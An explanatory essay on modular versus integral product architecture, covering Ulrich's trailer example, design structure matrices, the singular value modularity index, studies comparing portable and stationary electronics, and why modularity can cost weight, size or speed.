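# Modular and Integral Product Architectures and the Performance Cost of Modularity

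## What makes a design modular or integral?

A product's architecture is how its functions are assigned to parts and how those parts are joined, and it can be more or less modular or integral. In a modular architecture, each function has its own part or subassembly, and the interfaces (the agreed geometry, signals, forces or energy flow where two parts meet) let one part change without changing the others. In an integral architecture, one part performs several functions, several parts together perform one function, or a change to one part forces changes in its neighbours.

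A reviewer can examine a design in pieces only if it has parts that someone can understand and test without first understanding everything around them. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let work go on in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future. But modularity may reduce performance. Each module needs its own material and joints, and a designer who merged some modules might get a lighter, smaller or faster product. The modularity penalty is the performance that a modular design gives up compared with the best integral design with the same function, technology and design effort.

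The same choice now arises for AI design tools, which generate designs using learned models or automated search. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 AI systems on building everyday and mechanical objects, such as a wheelchair, as assemblies with parts, joints, materials and an order of assembly. Most of the strongest commercial models scored close to perfect on structural soundness, but they did less well at including every functional part and making joints move correctly. The benchmark also grades how sensibly a system divides the object into components, so even a clever single casting would not necessarily score well.

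### One part per function, or several

Most of the vocabulary for the choice between modular and integral designs comes from management research. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, divided product architecture into three elements: how the product's functions connect, which physical parts carry out which functions, and what specifications the interfaces between interacting parts must meet. The paper's running example is a cargo trailer.

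Described broadly, the trailer has one function, to expand cargo capacity, which a lighter-than-air trailer could also do. A more detailed description gives it six functions: connecting to a vehicle, protecting the cargo from the weather, reducing air drag, supporting the cargo's weight, suspending the structure and transferring the load to the road. One version has a separate part for each function: a hitch, a box, a fairing, a bed, springs and wheels.

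The body of the other version consists of an upper and a lower half, with no box, bed or separate springs. Both halves have slots cut into them, and the strip of material between two slots bends like a leaf spring. The cargo hangs on straps from two of these springs in the upper half, and the axle attaches to another in the lower half. Covers close the slots, and a nosepiece holds the hitch. The upper half therefore helps to keep out the weather, carry the load and provide suspension, sharing each of these functions with other parts.

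The difference between the two designs shows in the number of parts needed to offer customers a choice. Ulrich supposes two kinds of hitch, a fairing or none, and three grades each of weather protection, load rating and ride quality, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible trailers. The modular version covers all of them with 13 kinds of part (Ulrich gives the total as 12, but the list adds up to 13), while the integral version needs 73. The integral trailer's upper half alone comes in 27 kinds, because protection, load and ride all depend on it and each combination of the three needs a different one. A factory with programmable rolling and cutting machines could still make 73 kinds economically, so the count is a better measure of how far a change spreads through the design than of cost.

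To test whether a product has one component per function, Ulrich imagines it in its smallest pieces and asks whether they can be grouped into exactly one subassembly for each function. The pieces have to be grouped because nearly any product has more screws, washers and wires than functions. For many purposes, the groups don't have to be physically separable. Ulrich counts a region of a chip or a subroutine of a program as a component.

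### Coupled and decoupled interfaces

Parts with separate jobs can still constrain each other where they meet, so a modular architecture also needs decoupled interfaces. Ulrich calls two parts coupled if changing one requires changing the other for the product to work.

A specification of the joint between the trailer's box and its bed would give the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the position and size of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint has to bear. Ulrich draws two versions of this joint. In the coupled version, the box has a connecting slot whose gap has to match the thickness of the bed. A customer who wants to carry heavier cargo therefore needs both a thicker bed and a new box, even though the need for protection from the weather hasn't changed. In the decoupled version, no dimension of the box depends on the bed's thickness, so the old box fits the new bed.

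Almost any two neighbouring parts are coupled under some change to one of them. If one part ran 1,000°C hotter, nearly everything next to it would need redesign. Ulrich therefore counts only changes that alter a part usefully, so whether two parts are coupled is partly a judgement about what people are likely to want from the product later.

Modular products also differ in how their interfaces are laid out. In a slot layout, each interface is different, so a car radio cannot go where the speedometer goes. In a bus layout, the parts attach to one common element through the same type of interface, as lamps do on a lighting track. In a sectional layout, all the interfaces are identical and there is no common element, as in a piping system or a sectional sofa.

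### Function sharing and nesting

A conventional motorcycle has a steel-tube frame separate from the engine and transmission. Several high-performance motorcycles have no such frame and instead use the cast aluminium casing of the engine and transmission as their structure. The casing was already strong enough to bear loads because of what it had to enclose, so the conventional frame duplicated that strength. The designers reduced the combined mass of the frame, engine and transmission by using one part for both jobs, which Ulrich calls function sharing.

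Chakrabarti (2001), in *Sharing in Design*, objects to the name "function sharing". When a lamp's cable both holds up the bulb and feeds it current, one structure serves two functions, so "structure sharing" would be more accurate. Four table legs that together support the top would be true function sharing. The point is fair, though engineers have kept using the older name. Chakrabarti adds that a shared structure tends to need less material, volume and assembly work, but suits products poorly if people must often adjust them or trace faults in them, because each physical feature affects several functions.

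The housing of a car's transaxle, the unit that combines the gearbox with the axle drive, shows what dividing one part's functions among several parts would involve. In *Constraints*, a lecture at MIT, Whitney (2011) explains that this single thin-walled casting aligns the shafts, gears and clutches, retains the fluid, contains the noise and carries the driveline loads. Whitney's modular alternative uses a space frame for the alignment and the loads, a plastic membrane for the fluid and foam for the noise. This design is still not fully modular because the frame has two functions, and Whitney remarks that designers would not switch to it.

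Geometric nesting, the other common way to save size and mass, packs parts closely around one another. In a modern car, the wheel, suspension, fender and brake sit so tightly together that the wheel barely has room to travel. Each part keeps its own function, but brake cooling depends on the shape of the wheel well, wheel cover and fender, so a slight change to the wheel cover can require substantial changes to the brake disc. A region of the product becomes integral when nesting couples its interfaces or when function sharing removes the one-to-one assignment of functions to parts.

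### Local and global performance

Ulrich calls a performance characteristic local if it arises from one region of a product, and global if it arises from most or all of the parts. The brightness of the trailer's tail light is local because it depends almost entirely on the lamp, while mass, drag, noise and power consumption are global. The central claim is that a modular architecture can optimise local performance, but only an integral one can optimise global performance.

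A modular architecture can improve local performance because a manufacturer who wants a bright lamp or a durable tyre can buy a standard one and benefit from its supplier's years of refinement. If no standard part exists, engineers can still design and test a new one separately from the rest of the product. An integral architecture can improve global performance, such as mass and size, through function sharing and nesting. Every part adds mass, so when two parts supply the same strength, merging them could make the product lighter. Any clearance left around a part for a clean interface also makes the product larger. Removing these redundancies makes the product more integral by definition.

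"Only" is a strong word for a conclusion based on reasoning and a handful of examples. Ulrich describes the paper as conceptual and leaves measurement to later work. The argument is also strongest when better means smaller and lighter, which is usually the case, though a boat anchor holds better when it is heavy. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) later studied the trade-off directly in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, looking at constraints such as low weight and tight packaging. Whitney attributes much of the trade-off to the amount of power that a system handles.

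Ulrich thought that in most cases the gain from simpler project management far outweighs what a modular architecture loses in system-level performance. He was judging firms in which many people have to coordinate their work, and he gave no figures. So although he made the best-known statement of the performance argument for integral design, he did not recommend integral design in general. He was objecting to general recommendations of modular design by theorists such as Suh, who treats something close to modularity as an axiom of good design.

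### Mixed products and levels of modularity

The motorcycle without a frame has an ordinary ignition system, with a separate spark plug, coil and wiring. Ulrich observes that its designers gave up modularity only where it would have reduced global performance the most. Most products are hybrids of this kind, and the useful question for a designer is usually which functions to make modular and which to merge.

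Whether a design counts as modular also depends on the level at which it is examined. A tyre is highly integral inside, since its grip and cushioning cannot be replaced separately. Within a trailer it is a module, because the owner can swap it for another of the same size. A reviewer of the trailer might accept the tyre based on tests at its interface, without examining how it works, but the tyre's maker must examine this. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2007) write in *A Network Approach to Define Modularity of Components in Complex Products* that confusion remains over what modularity means, and they distinguish three levels. For the whole product, they keep Ulrich's definition. A system within the product counts as modular if its interfaces with other systems are concentrated on a few neighbours. A single component counts as modular to the extent that it lacks connections to other components,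 whatever its internal make-up.

Whitney instead distinguishes products that people can divide into units and handle separately, say in manufacturing or recycling, from products whose functions belong to distinct groups of elements. A product can be the first kind without being the second, so being able to take a design apart is weak evidence that one can judge it part by part. A car door, for example, can be divided into many pieces, but tight seals keep the rain out and also make the door harder to close, and no single piece is responsible for either effect.

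### The design structure matrix

Engineers commonly record connections between parts in a design structure matrix (DSM), a square table that Sosa and colleagues credit to Steward. The same parts label the rows and columns in the same order, and a mark in a cell means that the row's part connects to, or affects, the column's part. Here is one for four parts of the modular trailer, with the coupled version of the joint between box and bed.

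| | Box | Bed | Springs | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | – | o | | |
| **Bed** | C | – | o | |
| **Springs** | | o | – | o |
| **Wheels** | | | o | – |

An "o" means that the two parts meet but that a useful change to the row's part does not require a change to the column's part. The "C" means that a useful change to the bed forces a change to the box. Replacing the slotted joint with the decoupled one would change the C to an o and leave the rest of the table the same. Empty cells mark parts that do not interact directly, such as the box and the wheels.

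Many authors transpose the table, so that a row lists what a part receives instead of what it gives, according to *Reading a DSM*, a guide that draws on a 2012 textbook by Eppinger and Browning. Readers of other matrices should therefore check which convention they follow. The simplest matrices mark only whether a connection exists, and others use numbers or colours to show its strength. *Introduction to DSM* explains that analysts can reorder the rows and columns to gather the marks into blocks along the diagonal, each a candidate module, and that marks running both ways between two elements show that neither can be settled before the other.

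Such loops are easy to miss in a large system. Rutten, Etman and Warmer (2026), in *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes*, automatically generated a DSM for PROCESS, a program that optimises the design of whole fusion reactors by linking many simpler models. The program was already modular to a degree, but its dependencies were hidden in the code. The matrix revealed feedback loops, and they rearranged how the program solves them, which cut model evaluations by 20–50%.

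A DSM covers only part of Ulrich's definition. It records interfaces but not functions, so the upper half of the integral trailer would take up one row like any other part, with nothing to show that it performs three functions. Global performance is also hard to record, because even parts that never touch both add to the product's mass. Sosa and colleagues suggest either marking a dependency between parts linked by a product-level requirement, as when the clearance between two engine components affects how the rotor behaves, or adding the requirement to the table as a "virtual" part with its own marks.

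Whitney reproduces a larger matrix, from a thesis by David Craig, for a colour copier. The copier's parts are grouped by name, with separate charging, exposure, development, erasing and toner elements for each of cyan, magenta, yellow and black. The company hoped this grouping would let it sell a family of colour and black-and-white machines. But the marks are spread across the matrix, and the process controls connect to nearly everything. The complex colour process made black-and-white copies expensive too, and the company had to try to sell them anyway.

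## Are high-performance products less modular?

The marks in the copier's matrix are scattered, but comparing how modular products are requires a numerical measure. In 2005, Hölttä and colleagues used three metrics to test whether products with tight limits on weight, size and power are less modular than products that do the same job without those limits.

### The singular value modularity index

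One of the metrics was their own, the singular value modularity index (SMI). It starts from a DSM with a 1 wherever two parts touch or pass power or information to each other and a 0 everywhere else, including the diagonal.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of N simple patterns, where N is the number of parts. Within a pattern, every row is a multiple of the same row. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_N are the weights of the patterns, from largest to smallest. When the rows look much alike, or when most of the marks lie in one part's row and column, a few heavy patterns reproduce nearly the whole table and the singular values fall off quickly. When each part has only its own few neighbours, the table needs many patterns of similar weight, and the values fall slowly. The index measures how steep the fall is:

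SMI = 1 − (1 / (N·σ₁)) × Σ σᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁), with the sum running from i = 1 to N − 1.

Each term multiplies the drop from one singular value to the next by the larger of the two, so a drop among the large values counts most. Dividing the sum by N·σ₁ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and that result is subtracted from 1 so that a high score indicates a modular product.

Hölttä and colleagues test the index on three imaginary seven-part products. In the fully connected one, every part connects to the six others. A table filled with ones would be a single pattern of weight 7. Emptying the diagonal lowers that weight to 6 and adds six patterns of weight 1. The only drop is from 6 to 1, so the sum is 6 × 5 = 30.

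In the hub-and-spoke product, one part connects to all the others, which don't connect to each other. The hub's row and column are enough to reproduce the table, each with a weight of √6, or about 2.45. The other five singular values are zero, so the sum is √6 × √6 = 6.

Each part in the chain connects only to its neighbours. The singular values come in pairs and fall in three small steps, which contribute about 0.80, 0.92 and 0.59.

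| Seven-part product | Singular values | Sum | N·σ₁ | SMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 42 | 0.29 |
| Hub and spoke | 2.45, 2.45, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 17.1 | 0.65 |
| Chain | 1.85, 1.85, 1.41, 1.41, 0.77, 0.77, 0 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 0.82 |

The hub-and-spoke product and the chain both have six connections, so their scores differ only because the connections are arranged differently. Hölttä and colleagues call the chain fully modular and the hub "bus-modular", a step towards integral. But Ulrich counts a bus layout as one form of modular architecture. A product's SMI can therefore fall just because the product has moved from one modular layout to another.

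The index also ignores whether a connection is coupled. The box, bed, springs and wheels of Ulrich's trailer form a chain of four parts, which scores 0.75. Replacing the slotted joint between the box and bed with the decoupled one leaves the score at 0.75, even though the bed can now be made thicker without changing the box.

Scores also depend on the number of parts. The formula gives 2/N for a fully connected product and 1 − √(N − 1)/N for a hub. With 15 parts instead of seven, the fully connected product scores 0.13, the hub 0.75 and the chain 0.92. Comparisons are therefore safe only between products divided into about the same number of parts.

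### Two phones and two computers

Hölttä and colleagues hypothesized that limits on mass, volume and power use make a product more coupled than one with an equivalent function and much looser limits. They had been struck by aircraft proposals such as the blended wing body, which merges wing, fuselage and tail, but they tested the idea on consumer electronics. They took apart a 1996 Sony desk phone and a 1998 Oki mobile phone, which was old enough to have no features that the desk phone lacked. They also compared a 1999 Dell desktop computer with a 2000 Dell laptop. For each product, they listed the functions and parts to about two levels of detail and recorded the connections in a DSM.

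Besides SMI, they calculated the number of functions per component, which should be higher in an integral product because each part does more. The paper's formula divides components by functions, but the results table lists functions per component, and the argument only works with that ratio.

The remaining metric, by Guo and Gershenson, requires dividing the parts into modules first. For each module, it takes the fraction of cells inside the module that are marked and subtracts the fraction of marked cells among those linking the module to the rest of the product. The score is the average over all modules. Suppose six parts form two triangles, with each part connected to the other two in its triangle and a single joint between the triangles. Treating each triangle as a module gives 6/9 − 1/9 = 0.56. Dividing the same parts into three pairs, with the middle pair spanning the joint, gives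 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17. The better division is obvious here, but much less so in a real product. Hölttä and colleagues found the metric sensitive to this choice and designed SMI to avoid that sensitivity.

| | SMI | Functions per component | Guo and Gershenson score | Connectivity between modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
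| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Laptop | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The last column is the part of the Guo and Gershenson score that measures connections across module boundaries. The portable product in each pair is more integral on every metric. Each portable product has one part that connects to nearly everything, the upper case in the mobile phone and the motherboard in the laptop. Hölttä and colleagues accepted the hypothesis and added that both portable products are closer to a hub structure than to a fully connected one.

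Some of these gaps are much more convincing than others. The laptop has 35% more functions per component than the desktop and five times the connectivity between modules. The phones' Guo and Gershenson scores differ by only 0.02, because the mobile phone has denser connections both inside and between its modules. The two computers differ by about 0.035 on SMI before rounding, but part count alone could account for that gap. The desktop's matrix has more parts, and adding seven spokes to a 15-part hub raises its SMI by 0.04 without changing the layout. The phones' SMI gap of 0.09 is better evidence because their matrices are roughly equal in size.

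Even so, two pairs of products are weak evidence for a general principle about engineering systems. The paper's own plan was to analyse a large range of systems.

### Larger samples

Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007), in *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, returned to the question using SMI and a simpler measure, the non-zero fraction, which is the share of a matrix's cells that hold a mark. In a companion paper, *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems*, the non-zero fractions of 15 products and systems typically lay between 0.05 and 0.4, and their SMI ranged from 0.05 (very integral) to 0.95 (very modular). The companion paper again concludes that designing a product to be portable makes it more integral than a functionally equivalent product not designed to be portable.

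These SMI values do not fit the 2005 formula. The sum in that formula is at most σ₁², and if 40% of the cells hold a mark, σ₁ is at most √0.4 × N. The score then cannot fall below about 0.37, so a score of 0.05 must come from a different definition of the index. A score of 0.78 from 2005 may therefore describe a quite different product from the same score in 2007.

The companion paper also compares the real products with randomly generated matrices of equal size and density, which all scored between 0.25 and 0.45. It concludes that strong modularity and strong integrality both result from deliberate design. The comparison shows that real products are not random networks. But parts in a physical object mostly connect to whatever is next to them, and a random matrix has no such restriction. Geometry could therefore push a product outside the random range even if nobody decided how modular it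 should be.

Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto (2007), in *Are Modular Products Larger Than Integral Products?*, came closer to measuring something customers care about. They kept the phones and computers from 2005 and added a Walkman, paired with a larger cassette player, and a portable CD player, paired with one made for a home stereo. For each product they measured a packaging factor, the share of its total volume that its contents fill. For the smaller products, they pressed modelling clay into every visible gap, closed the case, and measured the clay's volume by the water it displaced.

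| Pair | Packaging factor, portable | Packaging factor, stationary or larger |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Computers | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Cassette players | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| CD players | 0.76 | 0.19 |

The portable product is more tightly packed in all four pairs. If the desktop's contents filled its case as tightly as the laptop's, the case could be a fifth of its size. Celona and colleagues conclude from this that modular products need not be larger than integral ones. The home CD player, for instance, is mostly empty because it has to match the standard width of other stereo units, and its mechanism would fit in a much smaller box.

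This is the most direct challenge to the idea that modularity makes products larger. It is persuasive for the CD player but less so for the desktop. Some of the empty space in a desktop lets air through, leaves room for extra cards and makes the parts accessible, so removing it might reduce the modularity that the metrics measured. Celona and colleagues didn't repack any of the products to test this. They also reported only the ratio of filled to total volume, so their results don't show whether the modular products' parts were bulkier.

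The added pairs are weaker evidence for the 2005 hypothesis than the original ones. The CD players score almost the same on the Guo and Gershenson metric, at 0.42 and 0.43. The Walkman is more integral than the larger cassette player on that metric (0.15 against 0.20) but more modular by functions per component (1.85 against 2.22). Celona and colleagues suspect that the functions-per-component ratio is misleading here, because they think it is informative only if both products have the same number of functions. They also acknowledge that the Walkman may be the more modular of the two.

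### Disagreement among the metrics

The Walkman is not unusual. *What Do Coupling Modularity Metrics Measure?* (2014) reviews metrics based on connections between parts and finds that they capture modularity very differently, with no settled guidance on when to use each. *Integrative Complexity* (Sinha, Suh and de Weck, 2018) proposes another measure and describes a family of metrics based not on connections but on how similar the parts within a module are, for example in their materials, manufacturing process or supplier.

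Results for software are more encouraging. Lee and Lee (2015), in *Comparative Analysis of Modularity Metrics for Evaluating Evolutionary Software*, tested various metrics on artificial matrices and open-source programs and found generally high correlations. But metrics that correlate highly across a wide range of systems can still disagree about two similar ones, and the phones and CD players score similarly on most of the metrics.

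A good division into modules has to satisfy conflicting aims. In *Trade-offs Among System Architecture Modularity Criteria*, Sanai, Otto and colleagues (2016) ran a clustering algorithm many times on a cordless hand vacuum with 57 components and 89 interactions. The algorithm was designed to minimize both the connections between modules and the connections within them, weighted by module size so that it would not put everything in one module. Improving one made the other worse, even when the number of modules stayed the same. Making the modules more equal in size also tended to leave more connections between them. The vacuum therefore has a range of defensible divisions, and a metric that needs module boundaries can give each one a different score.

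Calculating SMI doesn't require module boundaries, but it does require a list of parts, so the analyst has to decide whether a circuit board is one part or fifty. *Model granularity in engineering design* notes that engineers often assume a level of detail is appropriate without checking how sensitive their results are to it, and cites several studies in which the level of detail affected the analysis. The number of functions per component is especially sensitive to this choice, because the analyst decides how finely to divide both the functions and the parts. Even the desk phone has about four functions per component, which would be far from Ulrich's one-to-one ideal if functions and components were counted the same way in both.

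The type of connection between components can also matter, but a matrix of zeros and ones records only whether they connect. Sosa and colleagues scored each component of a large commercial aircraft engine by how little it connected to the others, directly or through intermediate parts. The relationship between these scores and how much the components had been redesigned depended on the type of interface.

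### Portability and performance

These studies classified products by the constraints on them and then compared their structures, but none measured how much modularity reduces performance. "Performance" here means low weight, small size and low power use, and a desktop computer may well have been faster than a laptop of the same age. The paired products are also too different to give an estimate of the reduction. A mobile phone, for instance, needs a radio and a battery, and a desk phone does not.

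Hölttä and colleagues' choice of products leaves another explanation possible. They paired portable products, shaped by technical limits, with stationary ones shaped by business aims such as flexibility and separate development of parts, so both the technical limits and the business aims differ within each pair. The laptop's designers may have merged parts to save weight, or they may have seen less reason to keep them separate because fewer buyers would want to add cards and drives. Either reason would produce the same matrix, but a more modular laptop would have had to be heavier only if the designers merged parts to save weight.

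Tight limits can also favour modular designs. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) describes simulated networks that evolved to solve a task with two separable halves. Networks selected for both performance and few connections became more modular and performed better than networks selected for performance alone. The simulation penalised connections, and a modular network needs fewer of them. In a phone, by contrast, the limits are on mass and volume, and separate casings and joints add to both.

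## Why does modularity cost performance?

A modular product might be heavier, larger or slower than an integral one for four reasons. It has extra casings and joints, it loses the savings from having one part do several jobs, it often contains standard parts with more capacity than it needs, and its parts may suit each other badly because people optimised them separately. These causes have different remedies. For instance, good planning can stop separately designed parts from working against each other, but it doesn't reduce the mass of the bolts that join them.

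### Interfaces

A continuous pipe needs only its wall. If engineers split it into two lengths that a mechanic can take apart, each length needs a flange, and the joint needs bolts, a gasket and room around it for a spanner. Whitney adds that extra interfaces are places where things fail.

An interface can also reduce speed. Framework, a company known for modular computers, faced this problem when it built a desktop around AMD's Ryzen AI Max processor. Patel (2025) explains in *Framework Desktop Deep Dive* that this processor has a 256-bit connection to its memory, twice as wide as usual, and each line makes 8 billion transfers a second. Together the lines carry 256 gigabytes a second, which the large graphics processor needs. Framework first asked AMD whether the memory could go on a removable module. AMD's engineers spent days testing layouts and running simulations, and concluded that a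 module would work only if the memory ran far slower, so Framework soldered the memory to the board.

The repair company iFixit quotes Patel, Framework's chief executive, as saying that the obstacle to removable memory was signal integrity, meaning whether the pulses arrive cleanly enough to read. Each pulse lasts an eighth of a nanosecond, in which a signal travels about 2 cm along a circuit board, so the extra length and contacts of a connector matter. Framework had strong commercial reasons to want a removable module, which makes Patel's account more credible. But he doesn't say how much slower the module would have been, and a processor designed around removable memory from the start might have lost less speed. The computer's storage drives still plug into standard slots, and its main board fits any standard case of its size.

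### Single-function parts and standard parts

A motorcycle engine casing that doubles as the frame saves the mass of a separate frame, but combining parts doesn't always save this much. Suppose a wall has to be 4 mm thick to contain a fluid, and a separate panel beside it has to be 3 mm thick to carry a load. If the pressure and the load never peak together, a single 4 mm wall can do both jobs. If they always peak together and pull the same way, the stresses add, so the shared wall needs to be about 7 mm thick and merging the parts saves only the joint between them.

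Standard parts waste capacity because they come in a limited number of sizes. Ulrich mentions enclosures that are slightly too large for a product and power supplies that are slightly too powerful. Firms often accept this because using fewer kinds of part simplifies purchasing, stock control and repairs. The waste depends on the gaps between sizes. If power supplies come in 200, 300 and 450 watts, a product that needs 310 watts has to use the 450-watt supply, which has 45% more capacity than it needs. With sizes 10% apart, the excess would never exceed 10%, but the manufacturer would have to make about four times as many sizes to cover the same range.

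Aircraft makers work hard to avoid this kind of waste. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) reports that the fuselage skins of Boeing aircraft typically have about four different thicknesses. An area the size of a hand can have its own thickness, sometimes only a millimetre different from the area next to it. A uniform sheet would have to be thick enough everywhere for the most heavily stressed spot.

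Even a module that isn't sold from a catalogue may need spare capacity. Its designers often can't predict what the neighbouring parts will do, and the owner may later replace one of those parts with something more demanding. Whitney points out that the designers may have to over-design the module to allow for these possibilities.

### Parts optimised separately

Suppose two chips share a laptop case, and a separate team chooses the speed of each, x and y. Each unit of speed is worth 1 to the customer. Powering and cooling the chips costs x²/2 for one and y²/2 for the other. Because each chip also warms the other, running them in the same case costs a further kxy, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly they are coupled. The designers want to minimise the total cost minus the value of the speed:

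C = x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy − x − y

At the best combination, a small change in either speed makes no difference to C. This requires x + ky = 1 for x and y + kx = 1 for y. The solution is x = y = 1/(1 + k), which gives C = −1/(1 + k), or a net benefit of 1/(1 + k).

Now suppose that each team ignores the other chip. The first team minimises x²/2 − x and chooses x = 1, and the other team likewise chooses y = 1. The net benefit is then 1 − k, which is a fraction (1 − k)(1 + k) = 1 − k² of the best possible benefit, so the teams lose a fraction k².

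| Coupling k | Best speed for each chip | Best net benefit | Net benefit if both teams choose 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 81% |

The loss from ignoring an interaction grows with the square of the coupling, so it is very small when the coupling is weak and severe when it is strong. This is a good reason to draw module boundaries where the interactions are weakest. Small errors do little harm in this model because the loss rises smoothly. If the chips shut down above a certain temperature, even a small error could cause a large loss.

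An architect who knows k can remove the loss without merging the teams by calculating 1/(1 + k) in advance and giving it to each team as a target. The teams can then build their chips without talking to each other, and the laptop still reaches the joint optimum exactly. So this part of the modularity penalty comes from ignorance of the coupling rather than from dividing the work alone. Ulrich describes something similar in modular projects, where a team led by a system architect sets performance targets for each component before detailed design begins.

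The architect doesn't need to know the coupling k precisely. If the architect's estimate is j, the loss is ((k − j)/(1 + j))². When k is 0.5, an estimate of 0.4 reduces the loss from 25% to about 0.5%.

The teams could also manage without an architect by telling each other their latest choices and redesigning in response. With k = 0.5, both speeds would go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and the loss would fall from 25% to 6% and then to under 2%. But each round requires redesigning both chips, which modules are largely meant to avoid.

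The chips are still coupled even when their targets are right, and this matters when something changes later. Suppose k is 0.5 and customers begin to value the first chip's speed 50% more. If only that chip is redesigned, the laptop delivers 3.6% less net benefit than if both chips were redesigned. That is a small loss for being able to leave one chip alone. The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know about the coupling before the parts exist. If nobody has foreseen an interaction, the architect is in effect estimating it as zero.

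### Signals and power

Whitney thinks such interactions are strong, hard to predict and impossible to design out in machines that handle a lot of power. The argument grew out of a disagreement with DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 1989 Whitney's group proposed to study products that combine mechanical, electrical and optical parts, such as missile seeker heads and instant cameras. DARPA told them to "get smart" and design machines the way engineers design chips.

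Chip design looked attractive because it took much less labor. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could take a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years (900 person-years), while an airliner with a similar number of parts might need 5,000 people for five years (25,000 person-years). Chip designers first create and test a small set of elements, such as logic gates, and store them in a library. They can then build very large systems from the library without redesigning the elements. But this only works if an element behaves the same way in a system as it does alone.

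Whitney argues that chip elements can do this because they process signals. Only the logical meaning of a voltage matters, so they can use very little power. A car's automatic transmission handles 50 kilowatts or more and an aircraft about 10 megawatts, and their purpose is to deliver that power.

The difference appears when engineers connect one element to another. Impedance is how much an element resists the flow of current, and machines have an equivalent for force and motion. If a source with internal resistance R drives a load with resistance L, the load receives a fraction L/(R + L) of the source's voltage. In a chip, the impedances on the two sides of a connection differ by perhaps six or seven orders of magnitude. With a ratio of a million to one, attaching one element lowers the voltage by about one part in a million, and attaching ten lowers it by about ten parts in a million. The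 driving element therefore behaves practically the same whatever the designer connects to it.

The disadvantage is that hardly any power reaches the load. A load receives the most power when its resistance equals the source's, and when the two differ by a factor of a million, it receives about four millionths of that maximum. This is enough for a signal but far too little to drive a propeller. Whitney remarks that a turbine and propeller with such a mismatch would be the size of a house and a small cooling fan, respectively. Engineers instead match the two, but then each affects how the other runs, so they can't design the turbine without knowing about the propeller. For similar reasons, they test engines and transmissions under load.

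Whitney goes too far in claiming that mechanical designers must always match impedances. A wall socket delivers plenty of power through a standard interface, and its voltage barely drops when someone plugs in a kettle. If the load's resistance is 20 times the source's, the voltage falls by about 5% and the source wastes about 5% of the power, but it delivers only 18% of the power it could deliver to a matched load. Power equipment can therefore have nearly independent modules if the source has a great deal of spare capacity, which is much easier to provide in an electricity grid than in an aircraft.

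The other half of the physical argument is that side effects are more powerful in machines than in chips. Chips produce heat and crosstalk, where a signal on one line disturbs another, but the power of these effects is low, and designers can move the lines further apart or add error-correcting codes. In Whitney's example, a chip treats any voltage from 0 to 0.5 as a 0 and any voltage from 4.5 to 5 as a 1, so small disturbances disappear at the next element. The worst side effects in a machine are about as powerful as its main function. At least half of a car's power leaves the engine as heat, and a jet engine's rotor will explode unless engineers balance it to within 0.01%. Heat and vibration also pass through whatever material is there, not only through the interfaces that designers specified, so even a complete list of a machine's interfaces omits some of its interactions.

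High power also makes interfaces harder to standardise. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are much larger and stronger than their signals require, because people have to plug them in. Manufacturers can standardise these pins without affecting the signals. A joint that carries high power has no spare size or strength, so engineers have to design it for its particular application.

Finally, machines need parts with several functions. Whitney's main example is again the casing of a car's transmission, which also provides a base for the output shafts and suspension. Whitney thinks that a machine with a separate part for each function would inevitably be too big, be too heavy or waste too much energy. Unlike logic gates, mechanical parts can also have extra functions that the designer can't avoid. A rotating shaft, for example, stores energy as well as transmitting it.

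The argument explains well why DARPA's advice was hard to follow, but it relies on physical reasoning and examples and doesn't compare modular and integral versions of the same machine. It also separates parts that carry power from parts that carry signals too sharply. Whitney writes that only supporting parts such as fasteners come from a library in mechanical design, yet his list of catalogue parts includes motors, which carry power. Framework's memory is the opposite exception, because it carries signals but couldn't run at full speed as a removable module.

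### Densely packed chips

Whitney concedes that real chips are less modular than the ideal. A library element keeps its behaviour only if designers follow rules about spacing and size. The more tightly they pack the elements, the more likely they are to need to check the whole chip for misbehaviour. Several hot elements close together can cause trouble even if each works perfectly alone. The 2002 version of *Physical Limits to Modularity* made this concession only in a footnote, but by 2005 it had become an important part of the argument.

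The library method spread in the late 1970s through a textbook by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway. Whitney calls the years from about 1978 to 1990 a golden age, when someone who understood logic could design a chip without knowing much about electricity. Because the standard elements had fixed shapes, these chips took up more space than chips a skilled engineer had fitted together by hand. But Mead claimed that highly structured designs clearly outperformed the earlier ones. A modular method can evidently waste one resource, such as space, and still produce a better product overall, presumably because designers are free to work on other things.

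By about 1990, advanced processors needed so many elements that designers could no longer waste space. A larger chip is also more likely to catch a speck of dirt during manufacture and fail. Designers packed the elements and wires more closely and again had to understand the currents and fields between them. Heat then became the main obstacle. A chip gives off more power per unit of area as it switches faster and as its elements shrink. Laptop makers added heat pipes and multiple fans, and Intel, which had sold processors as self-contained modules, began advising its customers on cooling. Whitney supervised Weinstein's thesis on this problem, *Power management as a system-level inhibitor of modularity*.

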